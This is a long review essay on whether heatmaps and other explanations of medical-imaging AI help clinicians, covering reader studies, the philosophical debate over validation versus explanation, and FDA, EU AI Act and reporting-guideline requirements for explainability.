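Clinicians do not always rate the maps favourably. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) tested a network's saliency maps with seven radiologists experienced in diagnosing distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases. The network combined two others, one suited to the whole image and one to local detail. The radiologists marked the diseased areas themselves, commented on the maps, and rated their satisfaction and trust.

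Combining the networks improved the predictions, but in the evaluation the maps still lacked anatomical precision and clinical usefulness. The comparison was small, because only five of the MRI scans had reference outlines from a senior radiologist. Even so, it shows that improving the predictions doesn't necessarily make the maps useful to clinicians.

Ten radiologists reading prostate MRI were more critical when Gulum and colleagues (2024) had them rate several attribution methods, which score parts of the input as heatmaps do. They found the maps hard to interpret, reported less trust, and objected mainly to the poor localisation. Their scepticism about the maps seems justified, but a badly placed map could also make a clinician reject a correct prediction.

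### Fifty-one studies and how much they can show

Ud Din and colleagues classified the results for each outcome as positive, mixed, absent or negative. The table includes all types of explanation, but only studies that measured the outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
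| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, including overreliance | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Attribution methods, most of them heatmaps, appeared in 37 of the 51 studies. The review concludes that they tend to improve clinicians' perceptions of the AI, but their effect on decisions and overreliance remains unclear.

Not all of the 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions measure what explanations add, so they are weaker evidence against that cautious conclusion than they appear. One example the review gives is the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the neurosurgeons, nearly all of which came from the AI's prediction rather than the heatmap.

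The quality of the evidence is also poor. The reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk, which adds up to 52, although the review included 51 studies. They rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, however well designed it was. That rule is blunt, but 33 of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and with so few it would be almost impossible to detect an effect like the 1.5-point difference in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

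In 21 of the studies, specialists inspected the explanations or answered questionnaires, but nobody measured how they made diagnoses. Twelve were controlled experiments with diagnostic tasks, and four took place in clinical practice or close to it. None followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust the AI, and the reviewers found almost no evidence on patient outcomes.

The review also omits the experiments by Jabbour and colleagues and by Sayres and colleagues. Both would have strengthened its finding that adding a heatmap to the prediction does little to improve accuracy, and Jabbour's would have added a large, randomised test to the six studies on safety.

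Reviews that look beyond imaging find similarly mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

### Do other explanations do better?

Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations based on examples or concepts. An example-based explanation might show similar past cases or a counterfactual, an altered version of the patient's X-ray that the AI would classify differently. A concept-based explanation refers to features that clinicians already use, such as anatomical landmarks.

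The main study supporting the use of examples is by Mertes and colleagues (2022), who randomly assigned 118 people to see either counterfactual X-rays or one of two kinds of heatmap. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, so the experiment is good evidence of how lay people respond to these explanations but only weak evidence of how radiologists would.

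Two studies by Cabitza and colleagues tested clinicians' decisions. In the first (2024), 16 clinicians saw similar cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the second (2025), ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than when they saw a single prediction, and their trust more closely matched whether the AI was correct.

Such explanations may help because they make clinicians compare the evidence on both sides instead of simply accepting a single red patch. A standard Grad-CAM map cannot prompt this comparison because it discards the evidence against the chosen class. However, these studies are small, and the size and cause of the benefit remain uncertain.

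Gallée and colleagues (2024) showed six clinicians scores for medically meaningful attributes, along with prototypes, which are typical examples that the network learned. These explanations made the clinicians more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result as evidence against attribution methods, although the explanations were concept-based and example-based. If they had counted it against those types instead, the contrast with attribution methods would have looked weaker.

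A larger experiment in 2022 directly compared marked regions with example X-rays as explanations for AI advice. In it, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Half of the explanations used a box to mark the region that supposedly supported the advice. The other half showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own. Radiologists made both kinds by hand, so the experiment did not test heatmaps from a real network.

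When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with example images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, which is no clear difference, so there was no sign that boxes helped physicians reject bad advice. Physicians also agreed with the advice more quickly when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment didn't compare either type with no explanation.

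The best comparison of concept-based explanations with attribution maps comes from two studies of prostate MRI. Gulum and colleagues (2022) found that attribution maps did not improve ten radiologists' detection of lesions. Hamm and colleagues (2023) tested interactive, concept-based explanations with seven radiologists and reported better understanding, trust and scoring of lesions. The tasks were similar, but the systems and study designs differed, so the type of explanation may not account for the different results.

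Concept-based explanations have also had some testing in ordinary clinical settings. Bashir and colleagues (2025) tested them on ultrasound scans of fetal growth with 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who judged the explanations useful in roughly three quarters of cases. This is encouraging for adoption, but it does not show that the clinicians caught more errors.

Clinicians may also prefer more informative formats. Spinks and Moens (2019), in *Justifying Diagnosis Decisions by Deep Neural Networks*, combined a written description of the findings with a generated X-ray for the nearest alternative diagnosis. Clinical experts rated this combination significantly higher than saliency maps. Unlike a heatmap, the generated X-ray shows how the image would need to look for the diagnosis to change.

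Written explanations can encourage overreliance too. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026), summarised in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists made the best diagnoses when a language model gave its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses instead, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Such lists are common in medicine, so a familiar format alone does not make an explanation safe.

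### Trust that falls when the AI is wrong

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites two studies in which explanations reduced clinicians' trust or understanding when the AI's advice was incorrect. A good explanation should lower trust in incorrect advice, but a questionnaire that averaged trust over all cases could make this look like a failure.

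*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes a similar response in interviews about an AI that determines how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions but did not help them check how the AI had combined the lesions into an overall stage. Their confidence rose when the explanation matched their own observations and fell when it exposed an error. Another type produced the most trust because it resembled clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort.

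A confidence score might prompt the same caution more simply. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with its probabilities, and finally with two versions of an outline around the suspected tumour. When the AI gave its diagnosis a probability below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide. All three effects were statistically significant.

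This response is useful if low-confidence diagnoses are more often wrong, as they tend to be. The evidence on accuracy is harder to interpret. Rezaeian and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high-confidence predictions, which they attribute to overreliance. It fell by 8.7 points with low-confidence predictions, yet they report only the smaller fall as significant (p = 0.020, against 0.675 for the larger). This is odd enough to suggest a misprint. They also say in their summary that high confidence substantially increased trust, but their results show no significant increase.

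A related paper by the same three researchers, also with 28 clinicians, found that more detailed explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues count this as evidence against attribution methods, but the explanations were probabilities and tumour outlines rather than saliency maps. In Rezaeian and colleagues' experiment, a separate network drew the outlines before the classifier made its diagnosis, so the outlines could not show which parts of the image the classifier used. Every clinician also went through the conditions in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results for the most detailed explanations.

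## Does justified trust need an explanation?

Doctors can have good reason to trust a model without an explanation if tests show that it is reliable for patients like theirs. Explanations matter more when someone has to challenge a decision, take responsibility for it or consent to it. But an explanation can help with these only if it accurately describes the model, and developers rarely test whether a heatmap does.

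Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, names the two main positions. The Validation View is that doctors may use a model's output once the model has met the safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. The Explanation View is that they also need an explanation of why the model produced that output.

### The case for relying on validation

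Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued for validation in a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*. One of their objections to heatmaps, as Holm describes it, is the interpretability gap. A heatmap marks an area but does not show what about that area affected the output, so the doctor has to infer this. If the colour covers the base of a lung, a radiologist who sees fluid there will probably assume that the network detected fluid, and will find the map reassuring whether or not that assumption is right.

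Ghassemi and colleagues ask instead for thorough testing in many diverse populations, with evidence that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately. They still see a use for explanations, which should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Ghassemi (2026), proposes that experts certify systems by testing their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

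One objection is that validation only gives averages, so a doctor who knows that a network is right for 90% of patients still doesn't know whether it is right about this one. But heatmaps don't fill this gap. When Chapagai and colleagues tested them on chest X-rays, the heatmaps added almost no information beyond the model's own confidence.

In practice, good validation is scarce. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 studies, most of which included explanations, in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. They had high overall concerns about the methods of 18. Many studies tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. The review's published text still contains drafting notes, so the count is a rough guide at best.

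In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the Validation View a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. On this account, doctors are justified in believing a result if the process that produced it usually gives trustworthy results. Evidence that it does can include comparisons with known answers and experimental data, checks that the results do not depend on the model's simplifications, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

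Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem, because a doctor who cannot inspect a network gets a heatmap from a second program and has no better reason to believe that program than the network. This is a good argument against trusting a heatmap without checking it, but it proves less than they suggest. Grad-CAM's formula is a few lines of arithmetic that anyone can inspect, and researchers can test whether its maps reflect the network by hiding parts of the image. If a good record can justify trust in an opaque network, it can also justify trust in a method of explanation. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent about transparency. They write that their theory does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

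### Does the comparison with drugs hold?

Medicine already uses treatments that nobody fully understands. The philosopher Alex John London gives the example of lithium, which doctors prescribe although neither they nor researchers can explain why it works. Chan (2023) responds to this example in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls the underlying idea a consistency argument, which holds that AI models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

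The comparison is weakest when a model moves to a new hospital. A lithium tablet contains the same compound everywhere, and although patients differ, human biology changes slowly. A network's input depends on the scanner, the image processing and the local mix of patients, so the same network could catch many cases of oedema at the NIH but almost none at Stanford. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge the problem, noting that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

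This difference is a reason for more validation rather than for explanations. Stanford could have found the oedema failure by testing the network on labelled X-rays from its own patients. Explanations are more useful for finding faults that this kind of test can miss, such as reliance on chest drains at a hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already have one.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs for another reason. They point out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users need some knowledge of how a complex device works to control its failures. Durán and Jongsma use MRI scanners to argue nearly the opposite, that doctors can be responsible for using machines they do not fully understand.

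Both points seem right. A radiographer has to know that a metal implant can distort an MRI scan, but not how the scanner computed each pixel. The equivalent for a diagnostic network would be a list of situations in which it tends to fail. That list would come mostly from testing, not from a heatmap for every patient.

Cinà and colleagues also argue that developers need not choose between validation and explanation, because they can do both. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and they often leave out the kinds of patients doctors see in practice. If an explanation showed before a trial that a model was implausible, developers could avoid the cost of the trial. But this argument supports explanations for developers, and Cinà and colleagues concede much of the case against heatmaps for clinicians. A single pixel has no medical meaning, so a doctor who recognises a kidney in the highlighted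 area cannot know whether the network recognised it too. Cinà and colleagues are more hopeful about health records, where an explanation can refer to a patient's glucose level and a doctor can judge whether it is relevant.

Chan would allow opaque models only for patients in desperate situations, or where doctors can confirm the result themselves, as a writer can check a spellchecker's corrections. Being able to look at the X-ray may not be enough for a radiologist to confirm a result. The clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues had the X-rays, and biased predictions still made them much less accurate. Chan's rule would also restrict models, no matter how reliable they were, that predict what no doctor can see in an image, such as whether a cancer will return within five years.

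### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018) recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people use models they can understand directly, such as a short list of rules or a points score, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. Rudin argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary.

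This argument shows that a post hoc explanation must be incomplete, but an incomplete statement can still be true. For example, "Covering the drain lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.2" may be accurate even though it leaves out nearly everything about how the network works.

Rudin's argument is stronger against explanations that imitate a network with a simpler model. In *Interactive Explanations of Internal Representations of Neural Network Layers*, Nauta, van Putten and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict whether comatose patients would recover after cardiac arrest. When they plotted the activations of its last hidden layer, patients with good predicted outcomes fell into one cluster and patients with poor predicted outcomes into another. They then fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients' brain recordings, to explain the difference between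 the clusters.

A neurologist found the tree plausible, and it put 91.3% of patients in the correct cluster. But its answers could not explain the network's prediction for the roughly one patient in eleven it put in the wrong cluster. Doctors may reduce care when the predicted outcome is poor, so it would matter a great deal which patients were misplaced.

Rudin objects that saliency maps show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses that part. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog. A reader who saw only the map for the correct class would find it convincing.

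Interpretable models would be an easy choice if they were always as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin's best evidence comes from data in which every input has a clear meaning. Three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors. Cinà and colleagues cite a similar result in medicine, where an interpretable model for predicting strokes matched the most accurate machine learning methods. Medical images are harder because a model has to find meaningful features in the pixels before it can apply rules.

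For images, Rudin recommends prototype networks, which add a special layer to the end of an ordinary network. During training, this layer selects parts of training images as typical examples of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. The network then measures how closely parts of a new image resemble these prototypes and predicts the class from a weighted sum of the similarities. The comparison is therefore part of the prediction rather than an explanation added afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from, but the example is birds, whose heads and feathers have clear boundaries. A faint haze across a lung may be much harder to represent with prototypes.

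About half of the prostate cancer grader's reports of pattern 4 still occurred without the features named for that pattern, which suggests that nameable features may not capture everything the grader uses. The grader wasn't designed to be interpretable, so this doesn't measure how much accuracy a model designed that way would lose. But it is a reason to doubt that a result from bird photographs will hold for every diagnosis.

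Prototype networks are also partly opaque. Their last step is transparent, as it is in a class activation map, but it relies on similarities measured using hidden activations, and the layers that produce these similarities are hard to interpret. Suppose the prototype for a collapsed lung shows both the lung's edge and a chest drain. A doctor can see that the network matched a new X-ray to this prototype, but not whether the match came from the edge or the drain.

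An interpretable model could be worth using even if it were slightly less accurate than an opaque one. Suppose an opaque model is right for 90 of 100 patients, and doctors catch 2 of its 10 errors. An interpretable model is right for 88, but doctors catch 5 of its 12 errors. If doctors never overrule a correct prediction, the final decisions are right for 92 patients with the opaque model and 93 with the interpretable one. This benefit depends on doctors catching more errors, but in the small study by Gallée and colleagues, explanations that included prototypes made clinicians more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

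Rudin proposes two policies. The stronger would prohibit opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The weaker policy seems a better starting point for imaging, because it would produce the comparisons needed to decide whether the stronger one makes sense.

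### Can an unfaithful reason help anyone challenge a decision?

People may deserve an explanation even when a model is reliable. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that doctors and patients need one for ethical as well as technical reasons. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. For example, a patient who is refused an intensive care bed has an interest in knowing why and in being able to correct a mistake.

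Holm's main argument concerns consent. Suppose an opaque system recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Holm argues that the doctor cannot support a shared decision just by saying the system is accurate, because the patient also needs to know why this treatment is more likely to succeed than the alternatives.

Durán and Jongsma reply that the doctor has to explain the treatments and their implications, not the algorithm. They think the threat to autonomy comes from a system that offers only one option, so they want it to rank several suitable treatments and give information about risks and side effects. This seems right for most of what the patient needs to know, and a heatmap of the breast scan would provide none of it. The patient should also know what the system ranks treatments by, since someone who cares most about avoiding suffering may reject a ranking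 based on survival. But a developer can state that once for all patients, because it is part of the system's design.

A reliable result also doesn't determine what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Explaining the algorithm would not settle which doctor is right.

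The review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that it is still unclear who bears professional and legal responsibility when an AI-supported diagnosis contributes to harm. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* points out that human reasoning is also opaque, but people can question a doctor about a decision. They might ask whether the doctor would still diagnose a collapsed lung if there were no drain in the picture. A heatmap cannot show whether a network would, but a developer can test this by covering the drain and running the network again.

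Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, argue that explanations can be valuable even if they do not reproduce the model's reasoning. People rely on human experts' reasons, even though these often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. Holm makes a similar point with the ideal gas law, which treats gases as simpler than they are. But this comparison is too favourable to heatmaps, because physicists know under what conditions the gas law becomes inaccurate, while doctors usually cannot tell when a heatmap is wrong.

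The best support for Hatherley and colleagues' view is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also had saliency maps. They were more likely to follow the AI's correct predictions and to overrule its wrong ones. The result is more favourable than those of the clinician experiments by Jabbour and colleagues and by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, and the experiment is worth replicating. If a map reliably has this effect, a hospital has a good reason to show it, even if nobody has established that it is faithful.

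It would still be a poor basis for challenging a decision. Hatherley and colleagues explain why in a note about a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money. The lack of money is real and would justify the rejection, but the manager actually rejects the proposal out of fear that their role will change, and would do so even if the money were available.

The same could happen to the patient who was refused an intensive care bed. Suppose the explanation given is poor lung function, but the model relied on a marker that identifies the patient's hospital. Even if the patient proved that the lung measurement was wrong, the score would not change. An unfaithful reason can justify a decision, but the patient cannot learn from it what would change the decision.

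The participants in this debate agree on more than their labels suggest. Defenders of explanation accept that models need validation. Cinà and colleagues say validation should be the default, and Hatherley and colleagues want hospitals to keep monitoring a system's performance once it is in use. Most participants also agree that an explanation shown to a clinician should be true of the model. Rudin rejects post hoc explanations because they are not fully true of the model, and Durán and Jongsma reject them because nobody has shown that they are. Cinà and colleagues treat unfaithfulness as a fault to guard against. Hatherley and colleagues, however, would accept an approximation that improves understanding or decisions. That is reasonable if a hospital presents a heatmap as a decision aid and has tested it as one, but not if it presents the heatmap as the model's reason.

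## What do regulators and guidelines ask for?

US regulators, EU regulators and the main reporting guidelines don't require heatmaps for AI that reads medical images, nor do they accept a sensible-looking heatmap as proof that the AI is safe or accurate. Where they address explanations, they mostly call for evidence that someone has tested them, but largely let developers choose the test.

### How image-reading AI reaches the US market

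The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance test results.

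The older device doesn't have to use AI, as long as the new one has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. A device without AI has no network to explain, so equivalence to it can't depend on a heatmap. A hospital therefore can't tell from authorisation whether anyone checked that the new device's heatmap is faithful.

### Why a heatmap cannot exempt image software

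US law does give weight to explanations for some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device at all if it meets four criteria, which the law firm Covington sets out:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain signals such as those from laboratory diagnostic devices.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information.
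3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software has to meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device. A network that analyzes X-rays fails the first, so it is a device no matter how well a doctor can review the basis for its output.

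The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with another version on 29 January. The statute itself excludes image analysis, so new guidance cannot remove that exclusion.

In one of the FDA's new examples, software takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnosis. According to Covington, the FDA may choose not to enforce the device rules for such software if a health professional checks the result and the other criteria are met. The software must not analyse the image itself, so a program could qualify if it reads the words "air around the left lung" in the written findings, but not if it finds the air on the X-ray.

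A heatmap would probably fail the fourth criterion even without the image exclusion. According to National Law Review, the criterion involves a plain-language account of the software's methods, data sources, validation and limitations, a description of its inputs and their quality, and patient-specific information. A heatmap provides only a little of the last item. If software recommends a lower dose because of a kidney test and a published guideline, a doctor can look up both, but a heatmap gives the doctor nothing comparable to look up.

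National Law Review reports that the FDA now also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can review a recommendation independently. This makes sense, because a clinician who is able to review the advice may not have time to do so. Even without an emergency, many clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues followed a biased model whose heatmaps highlighted the wrong evidence.

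### What the FDA recommends for explanations

In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which defines transparency as how clearly a manufacturer communicates appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". Logic here means how the device reached a result or the basis for a decision. Because the definition includes logic only "when available", a manufacturer can meet it even if nobody can describe the network's reasoning.

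The FDA went further in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell an AI device. The agency writes that explanations can increase transparency and users' confidence, but that poorly designed or untested ones "could also significantly mislead users". It therefore recommends that manufacturers validate explanations through appropriate testing with the intended users in mind. The draft doesn't define appropriate testing, set a minimum score or name a preferred method.

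The draft lists heatmaps as an example of a display that users can turn on or off. The manufacturer should describe who controls the setting and how it could affect users' decisions. The device's labelling should also explain any visualisation that adds context to the output. For a Grad-CAM map, a useful label would state that the colours do not show evidence against the diagnosis and that the scale may differ between patients, though the draft does not go into this detail.

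For AI that helps clinicians interpret images, the FDA typically relies on reader studies as the main evidence of performance. These studies compare how clinicians perform with and without the device. They are much better evidence than a set of heatmaps, but they test the device as a whole, so they may not show whether the heatmap helps. In a hypothetical example, radiologists find 80% of cancers alone, 88% with the AI's prediction, and 86% with the prediction and a heatmap. A manufacturer that compared only the first and last figures could report a gain of six percentage points, even though adding the heatmap lowered detection by two points.

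The FDA also recommends that manufacturers set endpoints and success criteria before the study, withhold the test data from the developers, and report confidence intervals. A collection of heatmaps from correct and incorrect predictions usually meets none of these standards.

In the draft, the FDA also warns that a network may learn shortcuts, which are features irrelevant to the disease, especially when different groups of patients come from different sites. To check for this, it recommends reporting performance separately by patient group, clinical site, equipment and other factors. Such reporting could have revealed the shortcut in the pneumonia network studied by Zech and colleagues, which scored higher on the combined images from two hospitals than on images from either hospital alone. It would be less likely to reveal that a network relies on chest drains, unless the manufacturer also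 separated patients with drains from those without.

The agency acknowledges that it may not be feasible to explain a deep network well enough for users to fully understand the basis of its recommendations, so they may not be able to verify its advice easily. It therefore has manufacturers test whether users interpret the output correctly and act on it safely. It also cautions that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control that risk. By the same reasoning, showing users a map that reveals that a network relies on the wrong evidence would not make the network safe.

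The draft also includes a model card, a short summary of a device for users and the public. The suggested contents include accuracy, known biases, failure modes and gaps in the data, but not explanations of individual predictions. A clinician deciding how far to rely on a device would probably learn more from this card than from a heatmap.

All of these are recommendations. The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means suggested, not required, unless the text cites a law or regulation. The document is also still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the agency's lower-priority list. On 1 October 2026 the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the following 12 months, Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

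### A framework from FDA scientists

In *Evaluating Explainability*, four scientists at the FDA's device centre (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) propose a more specific way to test explanations. They present it as research and state in a disclaimer that the article does not represent the agency's views or policy. Manufacturers don't have to use the method, and meeting its criteria doesn't entitle them to sell a device.

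The framework has four criteria, in the order in which developers would test them:

| Criterion | What it measures | Possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (stability) | Whether similar images get similar explanations | Add noise, or rotate or shift the image, and compare the maps |
| Plausibility | Whether the explanation matches expert knowledge | Measure overlap with regions that experts marked |
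| Fidelity (faithfulness) | Whether the explanation reflects how the model works | Randomise the network's weights, delete parts of the image, or explain a model whose reasoning is already known |
| Usefulness | Whether the explanation helps clinicians with a task | Compare clinicians with and without the explanation |

Developers can test the first three on existing data. Testing usefulness requires medical professionals, so Lago and colleagues would do it only for methods that have passed the other three. This saves clinicians from evaluating explanations already known to be poor.

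Developers would report the results on a scorecard. Its descriptive part identifies the explanation method and software version, the intended audience, the task and the model. It also explains what the method assumes, when it fails and how the developers validated it. The quantitative part gives the results for the criteria. The scorecard has no pass marks because the researchers think acceptable values depend on the task and the type of image. A hospital could still use it to ask a vendor for results that most published heatmap studies lack.

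### The mammogram case study

Lago and colleagues tested the first three criteria, but not usefulness, on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew the exact location of every lesion and could change the X-ray dose without exposing patients to radiation.

The study used Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM to explain the output of Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects. The network had been trained on images of fatty breasts containing lesions with a 7-millimetre radius, and the researchers tested it on lesions of 5 millimetres to make the task harder.

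The consistency test varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images. The heatmaps changed noticeably on all three measures of similarity, even though the network's accuracy stayed stable. A radiologist could therefore see a different heatmap after a dose change that did not affect the network's accuracy. The rotation results are less relevant to practice, since one example turns the image by 50 degrees, far more than a patient would normally move.

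Ablation-CAM was significantly more plausible because its maps overlapped the lesions better. One would expect this from the formulas, since only Ablation-CAM uses the network's score.

To test fidelity, the researchers randomised layers of the network and, separately, masked the area around each map's highest value. The network's accuracy fell when they masked the area highlighted by Ablation-CAM, but not the one highlighted by Eigen-CAM. This is the most useful result in the case study because it suggests that Ablation-CAM highlighted an area the network relied on. The Eigen-CAM mask is a partial control, since it hid a different area without the same effect, but a randomly placed mask would have been a better control.

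The researchers also count a large change in the heatmap as a sign of fidelity, which is harder to defend. In their example of higher fidelity, masking the highlighted area changed the map a lot but left the prediction the same. In an ordinary deletion test, an unchanged prediction would suggest that the network did not need that area. The changed map shows only that the map depends on the image, as the output of an edge detector also does.

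Accuracy after randomising the network is no better a measure of fidelity, because scrambling the weights damages the network's predictions whichever map a developer draws. Lago and colleagues warn that accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that both methods had high fidelity. They also acknowledge that a fall in accuracy after any of these changes can have several causes.

The case study shows that the tests are practical and that two common methods can get quite different results. It doesn't show that Ablation-CAM is good enough for clinical use, because it covers only one network on artificial images and no clinician used the maps.

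### Problems with the order of the criteria

If developers test plausibility before fidelity, they could discard the maps most useful to them, such as one that correctly shows that a network relies on a hospital's marker. Lago and colleagues give a similar example, in which a map highlights patient information in the background, and recommend judging plausibility and fidelity independently. But they also want a method to pass both tests before clinicians see it.

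Their order is reasonable for screening maps to show to clinicians, the users they focus on. But if a map is implausible, developers should test the network before rejecting the explanation method.

A heatmap can also easily meet the first two criteria without depending on the network. A map that is identical for every patient is perfectly consistent, and in the X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, such a map located disease better than most of the heatmap methods did. Only a fidelity test would show that the map is unrelated to the network.

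Lago and colleagues would count an explanation as useful if it made clinicians either more accurate or faster, but speed should count as a benefit only if clinicians remain accurate when the AI is wrong. In the 2022 experiment, boxes on X-rays led the 220 physicians to agree with the AI's advice more quickly, whether the advice was right or wrong.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. This rule covers most software that helps diagnose disease from images. Three of the Act's provisions are relevant to explanations.

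Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. A manufacturer can therefore comply without a heatmap, as it can under the FDA's "when available" wording.

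Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't require any particular one. A heatmap that made doctors more likely to accept wrong predictions would work against this article, even if it was meant to support oversight.

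Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation has to cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which is different from a map of the network's activations. The right applies to uses listed in Annex III, which include triaging emergency patients but not ordinary diagnosis from images. A patient whom an AI has ranked low in an emergency queue may therefore have this right, but a patient whose X-ray an AI has read usually doesn't.

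The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Manufacturers already have to meet the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence of safety and performance.

### Reporting guidelines

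Journals and researchers use separate guidelines for what a study should report. These guidelines have no legal force, but they could improve the evidence that regulators and hospitals see.

CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging that was updated in 2024, deals with heatmaps most directly. Under one item, researchers who use a method such as saliency maps should describe it and report how they validated it. A paper that prints a few Grad-CAM images without validation does not satisfy this item. But CLAIM doesn't specify what counts as validation, so researchers could report that a radiologist found the maps sensible without testing whether the maps are faithful to the model.

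FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline published in 2025, is more demanding. It recommends that developers first establish with users whether they need explanations and what kind. Developers should then test quantitatively whether the explanations are correct and study how they affect users, including harmful effects such as giving clinicians too much confidence in the AI. These recommendations come closest to covering both faithfulness and clinical benefit, although they don't specify which tests to use.

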